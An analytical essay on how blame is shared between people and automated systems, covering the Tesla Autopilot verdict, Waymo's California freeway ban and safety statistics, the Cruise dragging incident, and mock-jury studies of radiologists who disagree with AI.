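In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, and the driver, George McGee, 67% responsible. McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

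Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the award against Tesla was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two amounts are Tesla's 33% share of losses that the jury valued at $129 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* notes that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

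The jury put more of the fault on the human, as Awad and colleagues would have expected, but it also held the manufacturer partly at fault. The jurors had evidence that the participants in those experiments did not. According to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, they saw internal Tesla documents and could compare the company's marketing with what Autopilot actually did. McGee is not a very good example of the moral crumple zone, since he had taken his eyes off the road at speed and Tesla was to pay most of the damages.

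Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber supports Tesla, as does the Washington Legal Foundation. The Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation.

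### What a carmaker gains from keeping a driver

A manufacturer may gain by keeping a human nominally in control if the human takes part of the blame. In Study 2 by Awad and colleagues, the machine scored 76 when it drove alone and 60 when it had a human backup. If the harm a company suffers from blame were proportional to these ratings, which is a big assumption, it could have about 27% more of these crashes with a human backup and suffer the same total harm. The human would have to prevent enough crashes to offset that increase, and whether human checkers catch errors is a separate question.

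If Tesla had to pay only its 33% share of the losses in the Florida verdict, having a driver to blame would save it about two thirds of the bill. But with punitive damages, the full award is $242.6 million, almost 1.9 times the losses that the jury found, so Tesla would pay more than if it had been held fully responsible without punitive damages.

Tesla also says that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's report on the February ruling (2026). Applying that limit to Tesla's share would reduce the total to about $170 million, still around 1.3 times the full losses. If the court removed the punitive damages, the incentive to keep a driver who can take the blame would be much stronger. But this is one unusually large verdict, and a company would also have to consider crashes that never lead to a lawsuit and those it settles.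 Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another case over an Autopilot death in September.

There is good evidence that manufacturers try to keep responsibility with the driver. Beckers and colleagues point out that manufacturers do this through terms of use that require drivers to stay alert and ready to take over at any time. In the Florida case, Tesla argued that driver error, not the car's design, caused the crash (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). Tesla also has a lobbying firm working on liability for driver-assistance systems in Florida, according to a July 2026 report on the Chinese news site Ifeng. A state bill to limit that liability stalled in committee in March.

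None of this shows that a company has kept a human in the driver's seat in order to have someone to blame. A company may have simpler reasons, such as a car that can't drive safely by itself or buyers who want the option of driving. When Arnestad and colleagues offered 97 Americans a choice of autonomous cars, most wanted a manual mode even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better without it. A company that sells them a car with a manual mode gives them what they want and also reduces its own share of the blame.

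Better evidence would be internal documents showing that a company weighed liability when deciding how much control to give the driver, or a change in the cars it offers after liability rules change. Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers might respond too, by choosing cars that are likely to be blamed for a crash, or even by leaving a machine's mistake uncorrected so that the blame stays with the machine.

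The incentive to keep a human at the wheel probably also depends on who pays for the supervision. The manufacturer of a private car pays nothing, because the owner supervises the car for free. A taxi company has to pay a safety driver's wages on every trip, so keeping one would be worthwhile only if the driver greatly reduced the blame that fell on the company.

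## Robotaxis and the demand to be far safer than people

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver to share the blame for a mistake. According to the company's figures, its cars are far safer than human drivers. Even so, California ordered them off its freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into roadworks, although none had hit anyone there.

### Two withdrawals from the freeway

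Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 (Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A year later it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The industry had long expected freeways to be the easy part, since they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns (Planetizen (2026), *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*).

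*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding another hazard, or both. One passenger posted that his car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police, and that he "felt utterly helpless" (Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

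Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice of a defect followed by a software update, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo described the restriction as voluntary, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. By 29 June every car had the new software, which was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. The filing gives 25 June as the start of the return to freeways, but passengers seem to have waited until late July, when *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the change.

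Despite the fix, eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a robotaxi on Highway 280 drove onto the shoulder to get around Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and a video of it circulated widely. Waymo changed its software that day to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones (Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

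On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of their "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The order covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for commercial service and testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)), and lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo paused passenger trips on freeways in every market the same day, but the public did not hear of either decision until 17 November.

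Two more recalls followed on 19 November, apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where an officer directs traffic. The intersection recall followed a collision in which something briefly hid the officer from the car. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo had already updated the software for these intersections but was still working on the freeway fault. At the end of November, the only remedy for that fault was to stay off freeways.

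### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo's figures cover more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Sataua reports that, by the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over that distance, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

To get these percentages, Waymo first divides its own crashes by its own miles. It counts a crash whoever was at fault, so a parked robotaxi that someone rear-ends still adds to the total. The human rate comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. Waymo then makes two main adjustments. It raises the human rate, because people don't report every crash to the police while a robotaxi company has to report nearly all of its own. It also gives more weight to the parts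 of a city where its cars drive most, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. The reduction is

1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

If people had 4 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.72, for example, the reduction would be 82%.

These adjustments are reasonable, but the result depends on them. The correction for unreported crashes is an estimate, and a smaller one would lower the human crash rate. That rate also includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or speeding. A sober, careful driver has fewer crashes than average, so Waymo's advantage over that driver is smaller than 82%.

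Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. An update could have made the cars safer than the average suggests, or introduced a new fault that would not show up in 270 million older miles.

The robotaxi record is still too short to compare death rates reliably. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and about 36,600 of them died on the roads in 2025, which is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles. Having one death or none over that distance, instead of three, could easily be luck.

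The figures give even less information about freeways. Passengers could take freeway trips for only about seven months before the end of June, with interruptions, and only in some cities, so freeways probably account for a small share of the miles. Suppose that share was 2%, and that people have injury crashes at the same rate on freeways as on city streets. Waymo could then have twice the human rate on freeways and still report 82% fewer injury crashes overall, as long as it had 86% fewer in the city. No evidence suggests that its freeway record is close to that bad, but we couldn't rule it out from the overall figure alone.

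The construction-zone incidents would not have changed the figures, because the comparison counts crashes and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents. Waymo could therefore have 95% fewer serious crashes than people and still endanger road crews by driving past them at speed, so the DMV didn't have to reject the company's statistics to ban it. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near-misses, but the bill failed (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*).

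### How much safer people want the cars to be

At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, to imagine that robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but one had been involved in a fatal crash. The interviewer asked whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot. "I think that society will," she said, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the company talks about when such a crash will happen, not whether, and plans for it.

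Experiments suggest that people accept self-driving cars only if they are much safer than human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept a given level of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven cars. The level varied from person to person. For each type of car, they fitted a curve relating the level of risk to the share of people who accepted it, then compared the risks that equal shares would accept. People tolerated about a quarter to a fifth as much risk from self-driving cars as from human drivers. Half of them hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

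Waymo's 82% reduction means its cars are between five and six times as safe as people, and a 95% reduction means they are twenty times as safe. Both figures exceed the four-to-five-times standard that people in the survey would tolerate, but are far below a hundred times, which would need a 99% reduction. The comparison is rough because Waymo's crash categories don't match the risks in the survey. If it is approximately right, though, Waymo has already met the survey's standard, at least in cities. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

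In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan investigated the reasons for such demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. People were reluctant to switch to automated cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards, partly because of algorithm aversion and partly because most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are safer than 80% of drivers would see a car that is safer than only half of them as a step down. The researchers found both biases hard to change.

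If people set the high standard because they overestimate their own driving, it has little to do with blaming machines more. The same people might reject an average human chauffeur. Overconfidence should also matter less for robotaxis, because a passenger gives up somebody else's driving, usually a taxi driver's. The studies measured what people would want to use, so they cannot establish what people would want a regulator to forbid.

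Experiments by Liu, Du and Xu (2019) bear more directly on blame. More than 1,200 participants read about crashes that involved either a self-driving car or an ordinary one. They tended to rate a crash as more severe when it involved a self-driving car, even when something else had caused it. The researchers attributed this to the unease people already felt about self-driving cars.

In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested whether people who worry about human drivers demand less of machines. They used a nationally representative Pew Research Center survey, in which 49% of Americans thought people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. They measured how serious a local problem people considered speeding, phone use, drunk driving and similar dangers, and how well they thought AI would drive compared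 with a person.

Among people with similar general attitudes to AI, those more worried about local drivers rated AI drivers slightly higher. But the worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their ratings of AI drivers, and the two effects almost cancelled out. So despite the study's title, bad local driving does not seem to make people much more favourable to AI drivers. The survey also took place at one point in time, so a generally anxious person could worry about both reckless neighbours and AI without one worry causing the other.

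The demand for extra safety may also be specific to cars, since the German survey by Rebitschek and colleagues, which covered decisions other than driving, found no consistent sign of it.

### The case against waiting for nearly perfect cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many lives might be lost by holding automated cars to a very high safety standard. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy that allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the model, the first cars could arrive in 2020. Kalra and Groves varied how fast the cars would improve, how quickly people would adopt them and how much of the country's driving they would eventually do, and calculated the deaths under each policy.

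In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures tested. In the long term, it saved more in every one, and in many the difference was more than half a million lives. The result became a common argument against holding machines to a higher standard than people.

Waiting did so badly because the model's assumptions make it almost impossible for waiting to save more lives. Even cars that are only slightly safer save some lives every year. The model also assumes that the early cars keep improving, and that driving on real roads helps them improve, so releasing them early doesn't delay the better cars and may bring them sooner.

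The most doubtful assumption is that early crashes don't put people off. Kalra and Groves chose the speed of adoption in advance for each future, so a terrible crash in 2021 could not turn the public against the cars. A simple calculation (not RAND's) shows how much this could matter. Suppose that early cars are 10% safer than people for ten years and then become 90% safer, and that they do the same share of the driving throughout. Ten years at 10% save as many lives as 1.1 years at 90%. If a backlash against the early cars delayed the much safer ones by more than about 13 months, the early start would lose more lives than it saved. If the early cars instead improved steadily from 10% to 90% over those ten years, the delay would have to be longer than about five and a half years.

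That makes the public's reaction part of the safety calculation, even if the reaction is unreasonable. A company that releases mediocre cars early could hurt the adoption of later, better ones, including its competitors'.

The 2017 choice is now mostly historical, at least for Waymo. By the company's own figures, its city driving has passed RAND's 75% mark for injury crashes and the 90% mark for serious ones. California allowed these cars on its roads long before November 2026, and the dispute is about what to do when cars with a good overall record have one dangerous fault.

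### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

The 2026 order was milder than what happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

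The human driver caused the first collision and left the scene. But the dragging was the machine's mistake, and a human driver would probably not have made it, since most people who had just hit a pedestrian would get out and look. The DMV had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet that August, after a collision with a fire engine.

Cruise met with the DMV the day after the crash. The DMV later said the video it saw ended before the dragging, but Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff knew about the dragging but did not point it out, having planned to rely on the video to show it. The firm also concluded that a poor internet connection may have stopped officials from seeing the whole video. It blamed poor leadership and hostility to regulators more than a plan to deceive.

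On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, and two days later the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. A California State Assembly document records that Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers without a driver and to test without one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Some of the punishment was clearly for withholding information. Cruise paid just over $2.1 million for this: $1.5 million to settle with the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report, and $112,500 to another California regulator. Other costs were clearly for the error. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash, and settled with the injured woman for a reported $8 million or more.

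The largest penalty was the loss of the permits, and it is hard to tell how much of it was for the error and how much for the concealment. The DMV said both that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety, and it learned of the dragging and of the company's failure to mention it at about the same time. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's tests within days of the death in Tempe without any finding of concealment, so Cruise might well have lost its permits for the error alone. But it would probably have had a better chance of getting them back, because a regulator that has to rely on a company's crash reports needs to be able to believe them.

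This makes Cruise poor evidence that people forgive machines less than humans. A bus company that hid part of a crash from its regulator would also be in serious trouble, no matter who was driving. The case is better evidence that a robotaxi's mistakes are more visible than a person's, since the human driver got away while the robotaxi stayed at the scene with a recording of everything it had done.

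### A double standard or an unfixed fault

California's freeway order can look like a double standard. Waymo's cars had injured nobody in the construction zones, and the company's record elsewhere was very good. People also drive into roadworks. Around 900 people died in crashes in American work zones in 2023, and no state banned human drivers from its freeways in response. In explaining the order, the DMV cited how often Waymo's cars had entered construction zones but did not compare that with how often human drivers do.

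It can also look like an ordinary response to a dangerous fault that the manufacturer had failed to fix. Regulators require repairs to a faulty airbag without asking whether the car is safer overall than the average car. Waymo described the construction-zone problem in its June filing as a defect present in every affected vehicle. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May incidents. The cars drove into another closure even after the software change of 6 November.

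The details of the order fit this explanation better. It applied to freeways, where the fault was, and left Waymo free to drive everywhere else. To have it lifted, Waymo has to correct the fault, not prove that its cars are some number of times safer than people. The restriction that followed the first set of incidents kept passengers off freeways for about ten weeks. If the DMV kept the ban after a fix that clearly worked, that would be much better evidence of a double standard.

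Federal regulators are looking into a similar problem with school buses. Waymo's cars had stopped for buses and then driven on while the red lights were still flashing. This led to a software fix and a recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Most of the violations came after the company said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

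It is harder to tell whether California would have been as strict with a person. Someone who drove into closed lanes eleven times in six weeks would probably lose their licence. But Waymo's fleet drives far more miles in six weeks than any one person, so eleven incursions might be a low rate. A fair comparison would need incursions per freeway mile for both robotaxis and people. Even then, the regulator could have reason to be stricter with a fleet whose cars all share the same software.

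Publicity may have affected the timing of the DMV's order. Most of the autumn incidents happened before the video of the robotaxi and the Highway Patrol spread online, and the order came five days after the drive in the video. But the DMV also mentioned the three cars on US 101 in its explanation, and another failure happened on 9 November, so the department might have acted that week without the video.

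For years, California was more lenient with driverless cars than with human drivers over small traffic offences. In September 2025, police pulled over a car for an illegal U-turn, for which a human taxi driver would have been fined, and found that it was a Waymo with nobody inside to ticket. The state did not adopt rules that let police cite driverless cars until 2026, according to KGO-TV's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

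### Where the cars still drive

The order and the pause had a limited effect on deployment. Waymo's driverless service left the freeways but continued on city streets, where the company says it provides more than half a million rides a week. Its passengers now have to take slower routes on some trips, and some will presumably take the freeway with a human driver instead. The published figures aren't enough to establish Waymo's freeway crash rate, so it is unclear whether that is more dangerous for them.

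Waymo withdrew in Phoenix, Miami and Austin even though California's regulator has no authority there. The company may have judged that software with a known fault shouldn't drive on any freeway. It may also have wanted to avoid the consequences of another video, or of a first injured road worker, while it was trying to get its California permits restored. Either motive would lead to the same decision, and in this case the company's interest in avoiding blame probably made the roads safer for construction crews.

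Waymo is still testing on freeways, without passengers and with trained specialists behind the wheel. It must again pay people to watch the road, but only until it fixes the fault and convinces the DMV.

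## Radiologists, mock jurors and the AI that saw the tumour

A radiologist usually still signs the report when AI helps read a scan, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to blame. If the radiologist misses something, the patient can sue, and the jury may hear that an AI had flagged it. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues have tested how much this matters to mock jurors. In their experiments, the radiologist is always wrong, and the researchers vary whether an AI was involved and whether it was right. The experiments therefore don't compare blame for the same mistake by a human and a machine.

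### A miss that the AI caught

For a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein's team recruited 1,334 US adults. One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. In both cases the radiologist was being sued, and participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Answering "no" counted as siding with the patient.

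The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it passes as normal are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
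| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had caught the abnormality, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was 17 points higher for the bleed and 13 points higher for the cancer than with no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the share was 6 points lower for the bleed, which could easily be chance, and 2 points lower for the cancer. A correct AI hurt the radiologist's defence, and one that made the same mistake gave little protection. The researchers asked only about the radiologist, so the results don't show how much participants would have blamed the software company or the hospital.

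Bernstein thinks the penalty may come from people believing that "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. That may be part of it, but the reaction could also be fairly sensible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality and the jurors can see it. The defence can normally reply that it looks obvious only in hindsight, but that reply is much weaker if a program marked the spot before anyone knew the patient's outcome.

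A warning from a colleague might have had the same effect. None of the five versions included a second radiologist who spotted the bleed, so the study can't show whether the mock jurors put special faith in AI or just thought a doctor shouldn't dismiss a correct warning.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

Two of the versions included an error rate for the AI. One gave the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's flags that are false alarms, which the researchers set at 50%. The other gave the false omission rate, the share of scans passed as normal that contain an abnormality, set at 1%. In the brain-bleed case, when the AI had caught the bleed, giving the false discovery rate cut the share of jurors siding with the patient by 24 percentage points, to slightly below the level with no AI. When the AI had missed the bleed, giving the false omission rate cut the share by 16 points.

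The effects were smaller for lung cancer, at about 6 and 7 points. With roughly 136 people reading each version, differences of that size could be due to chance, though they were in the same direction as in the other case. The researchers suggest that the outcomes may have seemed more severe in one case than in the other.

Participants may not have used the numbers as a statistician would. A 50% false discovery rate doesn't obviously excuse ignoring an AI's warning, because if half of the flagged scans show real brain bleeds, a radiologist has a very good reason to look again at any of them. A 1% false omission rate can also mean very little. If only 1% of scans contain a bleed, a program that passed every scan as normal would achieve it.

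The researchers' explanation is that any reminder that AI is imperfect makes people more forgiving of a radiologist's lapse in perception. If so, a defence lawyer would want the jury to hear the AI's error rates. But the team tested only one false discovery rate, and a patient's lawyer might be just as keen to mention a rate of 2%.

### Reading the scan once or twice

In March 2026 the team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* using the brain-bleed case. An emergency patient with signs of a stroke needed a CT scan before doctors could give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes a bleed worse. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist reported none, and the patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

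About half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already in view. The rest read that the radiologist had looked at it once without the AI and again after seeing its result. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study. So reading the scan twice seems to remove most or all of the extra blame for overruling a correct AI.

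The researchers think people may see two readings as a sign of deliberate judgement, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* Some jurors might instead have held the second miss against the radiologist. But the experiment changed two things at once, because the second group read about a radiologist who took an extra look and who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that the early opinion might explain the difference by itself.

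A real verdict suggests that jurors do care how carefully a radiologist reads a scan. Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist’s quick CT read convince jury to OK $15.5M malpractice* describes a case over CT scans of a 74-year-old man who had fallen down the stairs. The radiologist had spent little time on the images, which helped the plaintiffs' lawyers win $15.5 million. The article doesn't mention AI.

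If radiologists read every scan twice, a hospital pays for more of their time on each one, but the legal protection matters only in the few cases that lead to a lawsuit. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls this a trade-off for each practice to settle. Patients may also benefit. His team has found that a wrong AI result can lead radiologists into errors they hadn't made without it, and an independent first reading might prevent some of those. The legal advantage doesn't depend on that benefit, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice even though doing so had caught nothing.

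### When the AI flags a scan that looks normal

Suppose an AI flags a chest scan that the radiologist, after looking carefully, thinks is normal. She can order a follow-up scan, which is probably unnecessary, or overrule the AI and report the original as normal. If she overrules it and is wrong, there may be a permanent record that the AI flagged the scan. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings on the stored images.

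A missed cancer is a much more visible mistake than a needless follow-up. The cancer eventually becomes apparent, and the saved record of the AI's flag shows who dismissed it. When a needless follow-up comes back clear, the patient will probably be relieved and may even be grateful.

Suppose, for example, that the AI flags 100 scans that look normal to the radiologist, and 98 of the flags are false alarms. A follow-up does the patient 3 units of harm, counting money, worry and radiation, and a missed disease does 100. Following up every scan would do 300 units of harm and prevent 200, so patients as a group would do better if she trusted her own reading, which would be right 98 times out of 100.

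But the patients and their insurers pay for the follow-ups, while she could be sued over either of the two misses. If she considered only her own costs, she would order all 100. In this example, follow-up is worthwhile for patients when more than 3 in 100 flags are real, but a radiologist protecting herself would order it for almost any flag that might be real. This is defensive medicine, care that a doctor gives mainly to avoid being sued, and here it means agreeing with a machine. Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird describes the same incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and says that patients then face anxiety, discomfort and further tests.

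The answer changes with the false-alarm rate. If 90 of the 100 flags were false, following them all up would cause the same 300 units of harm and prevent 1,000, so deferring to the AI would be good medicine as well as protecting the doctor legally. Agreeing with the AI can also do more harm than an unnecessary scan. In the stroke case, a doctor who believed a false alarm about a bleed might withhold t-PA from a patient who needed it.

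Experiments on treatment decisions point in the same direction. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated on a 7-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The design repeats a 2021 American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

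Americans rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. A doctor who gave the nonstandard dose was rated 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. The German physicians also rated a doctor who accepted standard advice above one who rejected it, by 6.03 to 5.31. This suggests that the preference for agreement may not be limited to lay people, which matters in Germany because courts there rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

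This does not necessarily contradict Bernstein's finding that an AI's agreement gave little protection, because the studies made different comparisons. Tacconelli and colleagues had no version without AI. Bernstein's mock jurors also judged radiologists much less harshly when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. In the brain-bleed case, 50% found the radiologist liable when the AI agreed, compared with 73% when it disagreed. Most of that gap came from jurors judging the radiologist more harshly when the AI disagreed.

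All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned about colleagues relying on an AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. One was unsure how recording whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice would affect their liability. A doctor in that position has a legal reason to hesitate over either choice, although the mock-jury results suggest that overruling the AI is riskier when the AI turns out to be right.

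### Mock jurors and real verdicts

The participants in these experiments read a short case description and answered alone, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists lose lawsuits. Jurors in a trial would hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together, which could shrink or enlarge the effect. In the self-driving car study by Stojilović and colleagues, a few more facts about the crash removed a small bias against the machine. The AI penalty is larger, but in the brain-bleed case, adding just one fact, an error rate, had a big effect.

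Real cases don't yet resolve the question. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there are few legal precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in radiology. Most malpractice cases settle privately, and the others can take years. AuntMinnie's *Misread CT leads to $23M malpractice award* reports a $23.1 million verdict in Maine over a piece of bone pressing on a man's spine, which a radiologist had missed in December 2020. The article doesn't mention AI.

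Earlier imaging technologies also took time to reach the courts. Berlin's study of lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the first lawsuit involving each technology came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI. The interval was getting shorter, but a lawsuit over a scan read with AI today might still not reach a jury until the 2030s.

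The experiments could affect what happens before then. A hospital's lawyer who believes that three quarters of jurors would side with the patient has a reason to settle, and to offer more. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who co-wrote the study, says hospitals could use such findings to decide whether to settle a case, what workflow to require of their doctors and whether to buy an AI product.

### Whether the fear keeps AI out of hospitals

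Despite the mock-jury results, a hospital that buys AI could lose fewer lawsuits if the AI prevents enough misses. In the worst case, the AI would have flagged every abnormality that radiologists still missed, and jurors would be more likely to blame the radiologist for each miss. With the brain-bleed figures, 77 such misses would lead to about 56 judgements against the radiologist, the same number as 100 misses without AI. The AI would therefore reduce the total if it prevented more than about 23% of misses, or 17% with the lung-cancer figures. This assumes that patients sue over the same share of misses in either case. A saved record of the AI's flag might make patients more likely to sue, and then the AI would have to prevent more misses.

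Tacconelli and colleagues likewise conclude that malpractice liability need not be a barrier to using AI. But fear of lawsuits may still influence doctors' decisions, and doctors had reasons to fear them before AI arrived. In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named a lawsuit as a source of stress.

The best evidence on how this fear changes after deployment comes from Glasgow. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), Steel, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 16 NHS staff before their hospitals introduced software that flags chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer, and interviewed 14 of them again at least five months after it arrived. Beforehand, liability was the radiologists' main legal and ethical worry. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon became comfortable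 overruling it and decided that it would not make liability a bigger problem than it already was.

Experience of the AI's errors probably helped. One radiologist said that "90 odd percent" of its flags were not significant, but still checked each one, and estimated that this might mean reporting 1,400 X-rays a week instead of 1,500. Another would have called some scans normal, but asked a colleague for a second opinion because the AI had flagged them. It isn't possible to tell from the interviews whether this was defensive or simply good care.

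The Glasgow study is a fairly weak test of liability fear because a radiologist still read every X-ray, and the software only changed the order. The NHS also generally covers negligence claims against its hospital staff, so a British radiologist has less to lose than an American one. Some staff refused to use the software, and only one of them agreed to an interview, so the study probably missed some of the most worried people.

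Patients in Glasgow disagreed about whether they would forgive an AI's miss as readily as a doctor's. Some imagined feeling "quite cheated", but one whose lung cancer the AI had helped to find pointed out that doctors miss things too. The patients expected people to become less tolerant of the AI's mistakes as they grew more confident in it. If they are right, the comfort staff felt after a few months may not last.

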